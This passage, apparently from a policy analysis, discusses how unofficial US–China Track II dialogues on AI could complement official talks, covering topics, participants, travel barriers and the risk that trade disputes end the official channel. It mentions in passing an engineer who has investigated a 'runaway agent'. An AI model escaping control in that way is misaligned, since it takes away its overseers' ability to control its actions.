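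Conveners of Track II dialogues could focus on subjects that officials are likely to avoid, such as open-weight models or hackers who work sometimes for a state and sometimes for themselves. If private citizens tried out a compromise on these subjects and it failed, neither government would be embarrassed. Another general discussion of bioterrorism would be less useful because, as Xiao points out, IDAIS and a growing number of Track II dialogues already cover many of the technical questions about misuse.

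They can also bring in people who are missing from the official talks. An engineer who has investigated a runaway agent could tell the economic officials which facts are available after an hour and which take a week. But Xiao warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that some may fear that taking part will make later travel harder. She recommends meeting online or in third countries.

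Official talks may make participants in unofficial ones more cautious. Once a government has taken a position on open-weight models, a scholar who used to speak freely about them may feel obliged to defend that position, especially if he advises the ministry that wrote it. Conveners could respond by choosing questions that officials have not reached yet, though the discussions would then have less immediate influence.

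They also have to plan for the possibility that the official dialogue will stop. It depends heavily on the two presidents getting on well, and its negotiators also handle the disputes over tariffs and chips. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV's syndicated correspondents that Democrats were signaling that they would push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress meets in January 2027. If Beijing responded by suspending the trade consultations, the AI dialogue would probably stop too, and the experts working on the incident channel would need somewhere else to meet.
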